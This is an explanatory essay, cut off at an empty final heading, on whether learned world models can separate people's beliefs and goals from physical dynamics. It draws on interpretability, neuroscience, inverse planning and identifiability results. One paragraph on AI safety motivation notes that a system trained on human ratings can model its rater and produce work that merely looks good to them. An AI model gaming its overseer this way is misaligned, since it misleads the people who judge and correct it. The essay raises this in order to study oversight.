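# Can Learned World Models Be Factored into Environment and Human Components?

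## What would it mean to split a world model into people and environment?

A world model is the part of a learned system that represents the state of the world and predicts how it will change. Neural networks that predict video, play games or continue text may all rely on one to some degree, and much of what they predict involves people. Footage of a kitchen might show water coming to a boil, which follows from physics, and a cook lifting the lid, which depends on whether she has noticed the steam and wants to add the pasta yet. A network can forecast both without necessarily using separate machinery for each.

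A factored world model would have two parts. The human component represents what people (or other agents) believe, want and will do. The environment component predicts what happens physically, given everyone's actions. A world model counts as factored if someone can change either component and the other still works unaltered. For example, they could make the modelled cook believe that the pot is empty and still get correct predictions about boiling water.

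### When a network has a world model

The term "world model" means different things in different fields, as Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, it usually means a learned rule for how one state follows another, which an agent uses to imagine futures before it acts. In computer vision, it often means a video generator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

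*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria for checking whether a particular network contains a world model, which none of the above provides. The criteria compare two simplified descriptions of the world. A person gives the first by describing the world directly, for example by saying that the robot vacuum cleaner is in the corner by the sofa. The second comes from the network. Camera input passes through the network's early layers, and a simple function, often a linear one, computes the description from an intermediate layer's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). The function has to be simple because an elaborate one could do the modelling itself. If the two descriptions agree, the layer contains a world model.

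Agreement alone is easy to find, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same description off the raw input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of social structure and geography, so finding such a picture inside a language model is weak evidence that the model learned it. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover the description from the output either. If one could, the training task would have more or less required the model to represent it. The world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, *causally complete* if it determines the output entirely, and *local* if it operates only for some range of inputs. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. Good performance doesn't show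 that any of these conditions hold, since a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without modelling the game. The criteria also cover only representations of the present state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, but those effects are most of the problem when the scene includes a guard or a cook.

One of Li and colleagues' examples is already a model of a mind. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of the text. When they held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations; when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a causal but incomplete model of the reviewer's state of mind. It is a very small human component, since it represents one mood but no beliefs,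 goals or other people.

### A guard, a door and a formula

Suppose an AI system knocks at a closed door. A guard sits on the other side. He hears the knock, forms a view of who is there, and either gets up to work the latch or stays in his chair. The door opens only if he helps, so a world model that predicts the door has to predict the guard. In factored form the prediction takes four steps, where "~" means "drawn from" and the upright bar means "given":

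- Observation: o ~ P(o | s, a)
- Belief update: b′ ~ P(b′ | b, o)
- Human action: h ~ π(h | b′, g)
- Next state: s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, h)

| Symbol | Meaning | At the door | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, s′ | physical state, now and next | door shut, latch sound, guard seated; then door open or still shut | environment |
| a | the AI's action | the knock | input to both |
| o | what the human can see or hear | the knock, perhaps a face through the peephole | passes from environment to human |
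| b, b′ | the human's beliefs before and after observing | "nobody is there"; then "a colleague is there" | human |
| g | the human's goals | let colleagues in, keep strangers out | human |
| π | the human's policy: the probability of each action in each situation | how readily this guard gets up | human |
| h | the human's action | lifts the latch or stays put | passes from human to environment |

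Several groups have proposed similar splits. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first predicts the other agents' actions from the present state, then predicts the next state from everyone's actions. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It gives each participant a separate mental state, makes responses depend only on that state and the information the participant has, and computes the physical outcome from the physical state and the actions alone. Others, including *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), call the human component a "mental world model". *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely physical model needs this supplement because it does not represent how a living thing's observations lead to its actions.

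The alternative is a single joint predictor, which sums over whatever the human might do:

P(s′ | s, a, b′, g) = Σₕ P(s′ | s, a, h) π(h | b′, g)

Say the guard helps with probability 0.8 and the latch gives way on nine attempts in ten. The door then opens with probability 0.72. A joint predictor can learn the 0.72 directly, with no quantity anywhere inside it for the guard's readiness or the latch's condition, and for this guard at this door it will do as well as the factored model. It fails when somebody replaces the guard or oils the latch, because it has nothing to adjust. (Nor does 0.72 by itself reveal the split, since a readier guard with a worse latch gives the same figure.)

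Competence alone does not guarantee that an agent's world model separates people from their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent reliably reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy determines a model of the environment's transition probabilities, within bounded error. But those probabilities depend only on the present state and the agent's own action. In a building with guards, they would average over the guards' choices rather than represent them separately.

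Any joint predictor of actions and outcomes can be written in factored form, because the chain rule of probability makes the joint distribution equal to the probability of the actions times the probability of the outcomes given the actions. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) writes a robot's whole trajectory this way, as an "agent" factor times a "universe" factor, and Zhu likewise treats policies and dynamics as different conditional distributions taken from one joint distribution. The guard's formula is a stronger claim because it omits two dependences. First, his action depends on what he believes and wants, not directly on the facts, so a burglar he has not noticed does not change his behaviour. Second, his beliefs affect the door only through what he does, so suspicion alone does not make it harder to open. Sun and colleagues warn that an undifferentiated internal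 state can give people information they do not have, which the first omission rules out.

The parts of a factored model can still depend on each other. Sun and colleagues imagine one agent pressing a button that opens a door half the time while another agent watches. A model that samples the door's state and the watcher's belief separately will sometimes produce an open door and a watcher who has just seen it stay shut. The belief has to follow from the outcome in the same imagined future. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, a 2025 position paper, objects that present social models lack robust physical grounding. That is a fair complaint about two models that never exchange anything, but the factored form partly answers it, because the environment component sends observations to the human component and receives actions back at every step. Chu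 and colleagues raise a harder point, that social change is reflexive, meaning that what people believe about a situation alters the situation. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The formula allows for this, but only through people's actions, which here are withdrawals.

AI safety researchers care about the split because people train and correct these systems. Training on human ratings rewards a system for modelling the rater accurately, and a system that does so can produce work that merely looks good to that rater. A model of the rater also has legitimate uses. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. If the part of a system that represents its overseer (whoever or whatever judges, corrects or trains it)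 could be separated from the rest, researchers could inspect, alter or replace that part without affecting the system's knowledge of chemistry or code.

### Where the person ends and the environment begins

The guard's body belongs to the environment. His arm has mass, his chair may block the door, and a model of physics can handle both without representing what he thinks. Sun and colleagues draw the line this way, giving each participant one physical and one mental state. They count everything outwardly observable as physical action, including words, tone, facial expression, gesture and timing. What a person is in a position to see also counts as physical. Some cases are hard to classify. A guard who jumps at a loud bang, for example, has acted without relying on his beliefs. Liu and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that minds, not reflexes, drive actions.

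A model of the mind also needs to separate beliefs from goals, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) separates them in a model of a player who searches a maze for keys hidden in boxes. The player's belief is a set of possible layouts, each with a probability. Opening an empty box removes every layout that had a key there. The goal determines the penalty for each action in each layout, and the player favours actions with a low average penalty, weighting each layout by its probability.

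The same arithmetic works for the guard. Suppose he assigns a loss of 3 to opening to a stranger and a loss of 1 to leaving a colleague outside. If he is 70 per cent sure that a colleague knocked, the expected loss is 0.9 for opening and 0.7 for staying put, so he will probably stay put. If he is 90 per cent sure, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.9, so he will probably open. He will probably also open if his confidence stays at 70 per cent but he minds more about stranded colleagues and assigns that loss a 2, because the expected losses are then 0.9 and 1.4. Someone who watches only the door can't tell which change made him open it. A glimpse through the peephole distinguishes the two explanations, because it should change the guard's beliefs but not his goals.

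### Probes, patching, steering and ablation

Four techniques supply most of the evidence about what a trained network has inside it. Take a language model reading stories about the guard.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from the network's activations, such as whether the guard thinks a colleague is outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued what information activations contain. It urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

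The other three intervene on the network. In activation patching, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe it in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one internal component's output with its output on another input, and records what changes. One might copy an activation from a story in which the guard recognises a friend into a story in which he sees a stranger, and check whether the model now predicts that he gets up. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. Researchers often build that direction by subtracting activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does to study emotional tone in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering's effect varies with the layer, the strength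 and the prompts, and that it can also activate an unintended, correlated feature elsewhere.

Ablation disables chosen neurons or modules by replacing their activations with zeros or their average value, then measures what the network can no longer do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally favors patching between two prompts, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal operating range than ablation does.

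### Four grades of separation

"The network separates people from physics" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes the output under the tested conditions, but neither identifies *the* mechanism.

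The human's state is **readable** if a probe can recover it. The test has to include stories in which belief and fact disagree, such as one where a guard mistakes a stranger with a stolen badge for a colleague. Otherwise, a probe for "the guard thinks the person is a colleague" may be detecting only "the person is a colleague". The probe should also meet Li and colleagues' "learned" condition by outperforming a probe trained on the raw text.

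In a **localised** split, the human's state sits in its own units. The test is to disable each set of units in turn. Without the supposed people units, the network should mispredict the guard but not the latch. Without the supposed physics units, it should mispredict the latch but still predict what the guard will try to do. Both ablations are needed because guards may be harder to predict than latches, in which case any damage to the network would affect its predictions of the guard first.

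The human component is **separately editable** if changing the human's state changes only the predicted human behaviour and its consequences. This doesn't require localisation, because a belief can be editable even if it is a direction spread across thousands of neurons. The test is to patch or steer the belief and check that everything else stays the same. If an edit makes the guard suspect a burglar and his chance of helping drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the door's chance of opening should drop from 0.72 to 0.09, but its chance of opening when he does lift the latch should stay at 0.9. Checking only the overall chance of opening isn't enough, because a clumsy edit could also produce 0.09 by leaving a 0.18 chance of helping and a latch that works half the time.

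Editing one thing at a time can miss this kind of problem. Kadu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised straight-line connection between components, patching one component at a time fails to detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of a standard class of candidate mechanisms when there are two components, and 71.4 per cent when there are five. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they had predicted from the connection was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together. Such interactions can be small. In one well-studied circuit, changing an upstream component altered the downstream component's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. Even so, a test of the guard should change his belief and the latch together as well as separately.

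The human component is **replaceable** if we can swap the model of this guard for a model of another without retraining the rest. We can test this by checking whether the combined model predicts what happens when the second guard is on duty, preferably at a door where nobody has recorded him before. Sun and colleagues prove a related result for their own framework. If the AI changes how it chooses its actions, the model's predictions of the physical outcome and of other people's responses to any given action remain valid, assuming the description of the action includes everything outwardly relevant about the behaviour. Replacing the guard depends on the same assumption. If the second guard wrenches the latch where the first one eased it, and the model represents both as "lifts the latch", the environment component will mispredict what the door does, however good the new model of the guard's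 mind is.

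## Does any known system keep minds and physics apart?

The human brain partly separates the modeling of minds from the modeling of physics, and some hand-written computer models do so by design. Both are concrete examples of what the two components could contain and what they would have to exchange, though neither shows that an artificial network would learn the separation from data.

### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

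Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use them to predict what people will do. Psychologists often test it with stories about someone whose belief is out of date, because the belief and the facts then predict different actions. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, gave such stories to 25 adults in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In one, a boy tears newspaper into strips for an art project and goes out to buy flour, and his mother comes home and throws the strips away. Other stories had a hidden physical cause, such as a pot of water left on low heat overnight that is empty by morning. In 22 of the 25 people, part of the temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, responded more to the stories about beliefs than to those about physical causes.

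Two other differences between the stories could also explain that result: only the belief stories contained people, and only they contained a false representation of the world. A second experiment tested both explanations. In its "false photograph" stories, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film develops. Participants had to say what the photograph shows. As with a false belief, the right answer depends on an outdated representation, but this one is on paper. Among seven people who took part in both experiments, the signal in the region rose by 1.6 per cent for false beliefs and 0.7 per cent for false photographs. Difficulty can't explain the stronger response to false beliefs, since the photograph questions took slightly longer to answer. Stories that described only people's appearance produced no more response than stories about planets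 and other objects, but stories about what people wanted did produce more.

The contrast between beliefs and photographs is reliable. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (2013) found it in 462 adults, though the hippocampus, the amygdala and other areas also responded more to beliefs. Researchers disagree about how specialised the right temporo-parietal junction is. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, argues that it does not respond only to thinking about minds. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used higher-resolution scans to distinguish a theory-of-mind region from a neighbouring one that redirects attention to unexpected events. Miao, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction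 processing*, scanned 90 people during stories and found that the usual theory-of-mind regions also tracked how much the characters were interacting.

Brain scans show where activity rises during a task, but not which regions the task depends on. *Theory of mind neural basis* (Saxe, 2018) cites studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation, which test that dependence and identify the same regions. Those methods resemble ablation, so they support a localised human component. They don't show that anyone could change a single belief without changing the rest of a person's predictions.

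### Towers, dots and the brain's physics regions

Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, looked for brain regions involved in physical reasoning. Twelve people watched videos of unstable block towers and judged either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. The researchers used the same videos for both questions and matched the questions for difficulty. Eleven regions responded more when people judged where the blocks would land than when they judged color.

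Only that question required a prediction, however, so the regions might have been involved in prediction in general. The next experiment required a prediction in both conditions. The same people watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved as if they were interacting socially. One dot then disappeared for two seconds, and the viewers had to imagine its path. Five of the eleven regions still responded more to the physical version, and one responded more to the social version. The five also responded somewhat to the social dots, as expected, because those dots couldn't pass through walls either.

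The brain's physics regions are also used for other tasks. About 45 per cent of their volume also responded when people did demanding spatial and verbal memory tasks. Fischer and colleagues compare the regions to a computer's graphics chip, which can run physics simulations but also suits other jobs with similar demands. *Distinct and shared neural resources* (2026) adds that areas that respond more to physical objects than to social agents also respond more when people have to remember more locations in a grid, and that people with stronger responses do better at the memory task. The behavioural evidence suggests more separation. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), people who did well on one physical prediction task tended to do well on others, and neither spatial ability nor working memory accounted for the pattern. The brain and behavioural findings could both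 be right if physical reasoning is a distinct skill that uses shared brain tissue.

The regions do seem to hold physical quantities. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) found that an object's mass was readable from these regions, in the previous section's sense, across different materials and kinds of motion.

These studies mostly set minds against physics, but everyday scenes mix them. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024) found a broad division between regions that prefer agents and regions that prefer objects. But when an agent's movement implied an obstacle and the obstacle turned out not to be there, both kinds of region responded. Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik (2024), in *Naive psychology depends on naive physics*, argue that people can't understand actions without physical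 knowledge, and they set out four ways the two systems might be connected:

- They work separately, and some later process combines their results.
- Psychology has its own private copy of physics.
- Each system can use the other's finished outputs.
- Each can also use the other's intermediate steps.

Liu and colleagues favour the last. The factored model of the guard and the door is closest to the third, since its components exchange only observations and actions. If Liu and colleagues are right, the brain is a weaker precedent for factoring than it appears from the scans, because changing how one system works internally could disrupt the other.

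The brain's language system also had to process the stories in these experiments first. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that this system extracts a shallow meaning and sends it to regions that model minds, objects or places. Other researchers have looked for a similar division among the neurons of language models.

### A psychology program and a physics program

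Cognitive scientists have separated minds from physics by hand, using a method called inverse planning. It starts with a rule for how someone with given beliefs and goals would act. The rule usually makes better actions more likely but allows for mistakes. The method then runs the rule backwards to find which beliefs and goals best explain the observed actions. In a well-known example from 2017, Chris Baker and colleagues modelled a student walking around a campus in search of a food truck. From her route, their program inferred which food she preferred and where she thought the trucks were parked.

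That program mixed code about belief with code about walking distances and brick walls. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, separate the two. They use memo, a programming language for reasoning about minds, and JAX2d, a simulator of moving bodies in two dimensions. Their example comes from an experiment with infants, in which an agent jumps towards a target while a screen hides the space beneath the jump. Is there a wall behind the screen? The calculation goes as follows:

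1. In memo, an observer gives equal weight to "wall" and "no wall", and assumes that the agent knows which is true.
2. For each case, memo takes every push the agent could give itself, described by an angle and a strength, and sends it to a short function written in Python.
3. The function has JAX2d set up a round body, add a fixed wall if there is one, apply the push and run the simulation for 100 more steps.
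4. The function returns one number, the utility: 1 if the body ended at the target and 0 if it didn't, minus the strength of the push.
5. In memo, the agent chooses each push with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.
6. The observer sees the actual push and updates the probability of a wall by Bayes' rule.

As an invented example, suppose the agent can only walk or jump, and β is 5. Reaching the target adds 1 to the agent's utility, walking subtracts 0.2 and jumping subtracts 0.6. Jumping always reaches the target, but walking reaches it only if there is no wall. Without a wall, walking has a utility of 0.8 and jumping 0.4, so the agent jumps 12 per cent of the time. With a wall, the utility of walking falls to −0.2, and the agent jumps 95 per cent of the time. If a wall was as likely as not beforehand, an observer who sees a jump should put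 its probability at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89. If gravity is weaker and jumping subtracts only 0.5, the unchanged psychology program gives jump probabilities of 18 per cent without a wall and 97 per cent with one, and the probability of a wall falls to 0.84.

Very little passes between the programs. JAX2d receives a push and a yes or no about the wall, and memo gets back a single number. The teams that wrote them had never been in contact. This is the replaceable kind of separation, but it is imperfect, because the Python function that connects the two programs defines the agent's goal of reaching the target with little effort. Goals belong in the human component, so someone adapting this design would have to move the goal there.

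The memo language also requires the people in a model to act on their beliefs and not directly on the facts, which is one of the conditions for a factored model. Chandra and colleagues imagine Zoe, who wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. If a programmer accidentally lets her choice depend on where Ali really is, memo rejects the program. A general-purpose probabilistic language runs the equivalent code, which predicts that they almost certainly meet.

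### Can social reasoning be sealed off?

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an objection that applies to any design of this kind. He argued that a mental module has to work from limited information, but deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote. Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny later extended the point to social judgement, using detective stories as their example. A suspect who claims to have walked along the beach at noon is lying if the tide was in. To catch lies like this, a social module would need access to everything a person knows, so it would hardly count as a module.

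Chandra and colleagues answer with a distinction from another philosopher, Peter Carruthers. A module might be limited to one fixed part of what a person knows, or it might be able to consult any part but only a little at a time. The second kind can be specialised and still use tide tables. They compare it to SQL, a language for searching databases. SQL can find two-bedroom flats near a station even though the software that runs it contains no definitions of bedrooms or trains. Programmers supply those for each task. Similarly, memo has general rules for choosing actions and updating beliefs, and each program written in it defines its own walls and distances.

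Something still has to pick the relevant facts, and Chandra and colleagues gave that job to a large language model, DeepSeek v4, along with memo's manual. In one test question, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus, and the model had to judge whether he thinks the friend studies at Irvine. The model listed nine campuses, estimated how well driving, taking the train and flying would suit each one, and wrote a memo program. Given the plane ticket, the program assigned Irvine a low probability. When the question was only about driving times, the model wrote ordinary Python without memo.

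This is a good answer to the claim that a specialised social module is impossible. But it moves part of Fodor's problem to the language model, which has no such limits on the information it can use. If the language model had omitted the fact that Irvine is within driving distance of San Diego, memo would have reached the wrong conclusion even though its reasoning was valid. A factored world model could have the same weakness if its human component, however well separated, depended on an unseparated process to select the relevant information.

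### Judging social scenes with and without physics

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs physics to judge social scenes as people do. They generated 500 animations of two trapezoids moving among walls, movable circles and four coloured landmarks. The trapezoids differ in size and strength, and each can see only part of the scene. Each has one of 36 goals, such as taking the blue circle to the red landmark, and their relationship may be friendly, neutral or adversarial. In 100 test videos, each watched by 20 people, viewers identified 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships.

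The researchers' model, SIMPLE, does inverse planning with a physics engine. It guesses the agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths, then simulates the animation those guesses would produce. It assigns a guess a higher probability the closer the simulated paths are to the real ones. The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Every alternative stayed below 0.6, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that takes video and text.

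The most relevant alternative was an inverse planner without physics. It used only simple facts, such as whether two things were touching or whether a circle was on a landmark. When the agents had unrelated goals, it was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral, but it identified only 35 per cent of their goals. A neural network called SocialGNN tended to classify a tug-of-war as teamwork, because in both cases two agents move along with one object. It got none of the relationships right in scenes where the agents competed for an object. Those scenes were also hard for SIMPLE, which identified 59 per cent of the goals, compared with 76 per cent for people.

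The results favour a model that combines physics with psychology, but they don't isolate the contribution of physics. The planner without physics was given only the simple facts, so it also lacked the exact paths. A cleaner comparison would have kept the paths and removed only the forces. The results also don't show that people run simulations like SIMPLE's. SIMPLE takes many attempts per video, and Ying and colleagues doubt that it reflects how people make quick social judgements.

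### What has to cross the boundary

The human component needs what a person can see as input, and computing that requires physics. SIMPLE represents each agent's beliefs as 50 possible versions of the scene. Anything the agent sees or touches takes its true position in all 50. When a circle is out of sight, the physics engine predicts where it would be now if it had kept moving, and the model picks a new position if the predicted one contradicts what the agent sees.

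The modelled mind therefore uses its own physics engine, and it matters whether that engine matches the real world. Suppose someone waxes the floor outside the guard's room overnight. The environment component should predict that he will slip, and the human component should predict that he will walk normally, because he doesn't know about the wax. If both components use the same simulator, the modelled guard will tread carefully from the first step. The jumping example has this limitation, since its agent chooses as if it had run JAX2d itself. Giving the human component a private copy of physics, as in the second of Liu and colleagues' four possibilities, would solve the problem, but the model would then have to learn what each person gets wrong.

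An agent's physical limits matter to both components. In one of the animations, the green agent is too large to get past a barrier, so the red agent brings the circle around to green and they carry it on together. Size and strength are physical facts, but a planner that ignored them would expect green to squeeze through, and an observer who ignored them might think green did not want to help. People can also be wrong about their own strength, so the human component may need to include a person's belief about their strength as well as its true value.

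Objects that carry information are harder to assign to one component. In a classic test for children, a sweet box turns out to contain a pencil, and the child has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect. In Chandra and colleagues' version, the pencil determines the true contents and the label determines the friend's belief. A physics simulator can represent the cardboard and the ink, but the label's meaning plays no part in its calculations. A note on the guard's desk saying that a colleague will arrive at nine raises the same issue. It makes sense for the environment component to supply the marks on the paper and for the human component to interpret them, because another guard might not know the language or might suspect a forgery.

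A guard can watch a security camera's recording tonight to find out who stood at the door this morning. The formula for what he observes, o ~ P(o | s, a), can handle this if the physical state s includes the recording. But the environment then contains something that, like a belief, can be out of date. A probe that seems to detect "the guard thinks the door is shut" might instead be detecting "something in the story represents the door as shut", which is why researchers also test language models with false-photograph questions.

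## Can observation alone separate people from physics?

Programs like memo and JAX2d keep minds and physics separate because people wrote them that way. A network that learns from recordings has no such separation built in, and the recordings may fit several ways of dividing the causes of events between people and things.

### Two models of the same door

Suppose a camera in the corridor records every knock and whether the door then opens. The door opens after nine in ten knocks. In model A, the guard helps with probability 0.9 and the latch never sticks. In model B, the guard always helps and the latch sticks with probability 0.1.

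| Chance that the door opens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same guard, same latch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New guard who helps half the time | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Same guard, after a locksmith cures any sticking | 0.9 | 1 |
| On occasions when the guard lifts the latch | 1 | 0.9 |

A longer recording won't show which model is right, because any sequence of openings and failures is equally likely under both. The same holds for any other model whose two probabilities multiply to 0.9. By the time somebody changes the guard or the latch and their predictions differ, it may be too late to find out which model was right.

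A second camera inside the guardroom shows which model is right. When the door stays shut, the guard is in his chair under model A and at the door, tugging, under model B. A single failed knock rules out one of them, and about one knock in ten fails. Less extreme splits take longer to estimate, but the camera still shows whether the guard or the latch caused each failure.

### Policy-physics entanglement

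*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) gives the general argument for two-player games in which an agent learns a world model by playing. Each outcome depends on both players' moves, so an agent that sees only its own moves can't distinguish the true rules from altered rules that have the opponent's habits built in. The paper calls this "policy-physics entanglement". The agent learns a joint-system model, which describes how the world works against that particular opponent. An environment model would describe what follows from each combination of moves, whoever makes them. The corridor camera can support only a joint-system model of the door.

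They also describe a related condition, action identifiability, which requires different moves by the opponent to lead to different distributions over what happens next. If the guard can either lift the latch or press a release button under his desk, with the same effect on the door, an observer can forecast the door without distinguishing the two actions, but can't work out from the door which one the guard took.

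Holeček and Lisý tested the argument on rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs doubled in rounds involving one particular move. They trained two versions of the same world model, one that saw both players' moves and one that saw only its own player's, 10 times each for 1,000 steps. Within 100 steps, both versions predicted without error when the game would end and which moves were legal. Both also learned to predict the players' observations without error, in about 200 steps for the model that saw both moves and 600 for the other. But the error in predicted payoffs fell to zero only for the model that saw both moves. For the other, it rose during training and settled at about 1.0. If both players follow the game's equilibrium strategy, always guessing a payoff of zero gives an average error of 0.96, so the model that saw only its own player's moves had learned almost nothing useful about payoffs.

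If both moves were visible, a lookup table would need only nine observations to learn this game, so the failure comes from the missing information, not the difficulty of the task. The failure is worse than in the door example because the guard's habits are stable, while the rock-paper-scissors players were still learning, and the average payoff of each move changed with their strategies.

Seeing the other person's actions isn't always enough either. If the guard never gets up after midnight, no recording shows how the latch behaves in the early-morning cold. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) makes the general point that learners can recover an environment's dynamics only as far as actions vary within the same state. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) deliberately varied simulated agents' behaviour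 by mixing in random actions. As they added more randomness to the training data, the world models' error against adversarial agents fell, by up to two orders of magnitude in a navigation task.

The method also assumes that any hidden factor behind people's choices affects the world only through those choices. Suppose maintenance staff radio the guard on nights when they have oiled the latch. He gets up only on those nights, and the door always opens for him. On other nights the latch would work four times in five. The combined footage from both cameras would suggest that the latch always works, but if it is oiled on half the nights, a replacement guard who has no radio and gets up every night will succeed only 90 per cent of the time.

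### One policy, many minds

Suppose the model has learned from the cameras both how the latch works and what this guard does in every situation. It can now correctly predict what the door will do after a change of latch, provided the guard's habits stay the same. But the human component is supposed to contain beliefs and goals, and a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine those.

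Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of this claim. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains everything else about how the person chooses, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so further observation adds nothing.

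Under these conditions any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, when a colleague knocks softly, the guard stays in his chair. Each row of the table describes a guard who would do the same at this knock and at every other.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To let colleagues in | Sensibly, except that he takes soft knocks for the wind |
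| Nothing at all | By following a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| To do whatever is on that list | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what is on that list | By taking the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To keep colleagues out | As someone with the opposite goal would, and he takes soft knocks for the wind |

Most people would choose the top row, or something close to it. The next three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, because they only restate the policy. The bottom row reverses the signs of both the goal and the planner. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as a penalty, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The guard in this row is malicious, but he fails at malice so consistently that he behaves exactly like a well-meaning guard with poor hearing.

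### Why simplicity does not choose the right mind

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that preference would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
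2. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines, such as a reward of zero or a loop that looks for the largest number.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within a small constant of the shortest pair that fits.

Describing the guard as malicious takes only a couple more minus signs than describing the guard as well-meaning. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a pair's prior probability. If the signs add five bits, the odds against malice are 32 to 1. In a programming language where they add one bit, the odds are 2 to 1, and the guard's behavior affects neither figure.

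Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't either, because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs but still admit mixtures, such as a guard who simply follows a list by day and follows it at night because he loves doing so.

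Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest one. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to include answers to questions on which people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, such as which choices count as irrational. Nobody has found a simple recipe for deriving motives from behaviour, despite thousands of years of trying.

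This is the weakest part of the case. The guard's behaviour came from a complicated brain, so any description of it will be complicated, and the shortest one might well work by modelling his goals and his bad hearing. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one, and a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair. Physics has the same problem in principle. A list of everything that has ever happened, with a law that events follow the list, fits the evidence perfectly, and physicists don't take it seriously. But even if the conjecture is false, the true pair is only a few lines of code shorter than its rivals, and a different programming language could make a rival shorter. An ordinary neural network offers even less assurance, because it doesn't search for the shortest program.

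### What extra assumptions can do

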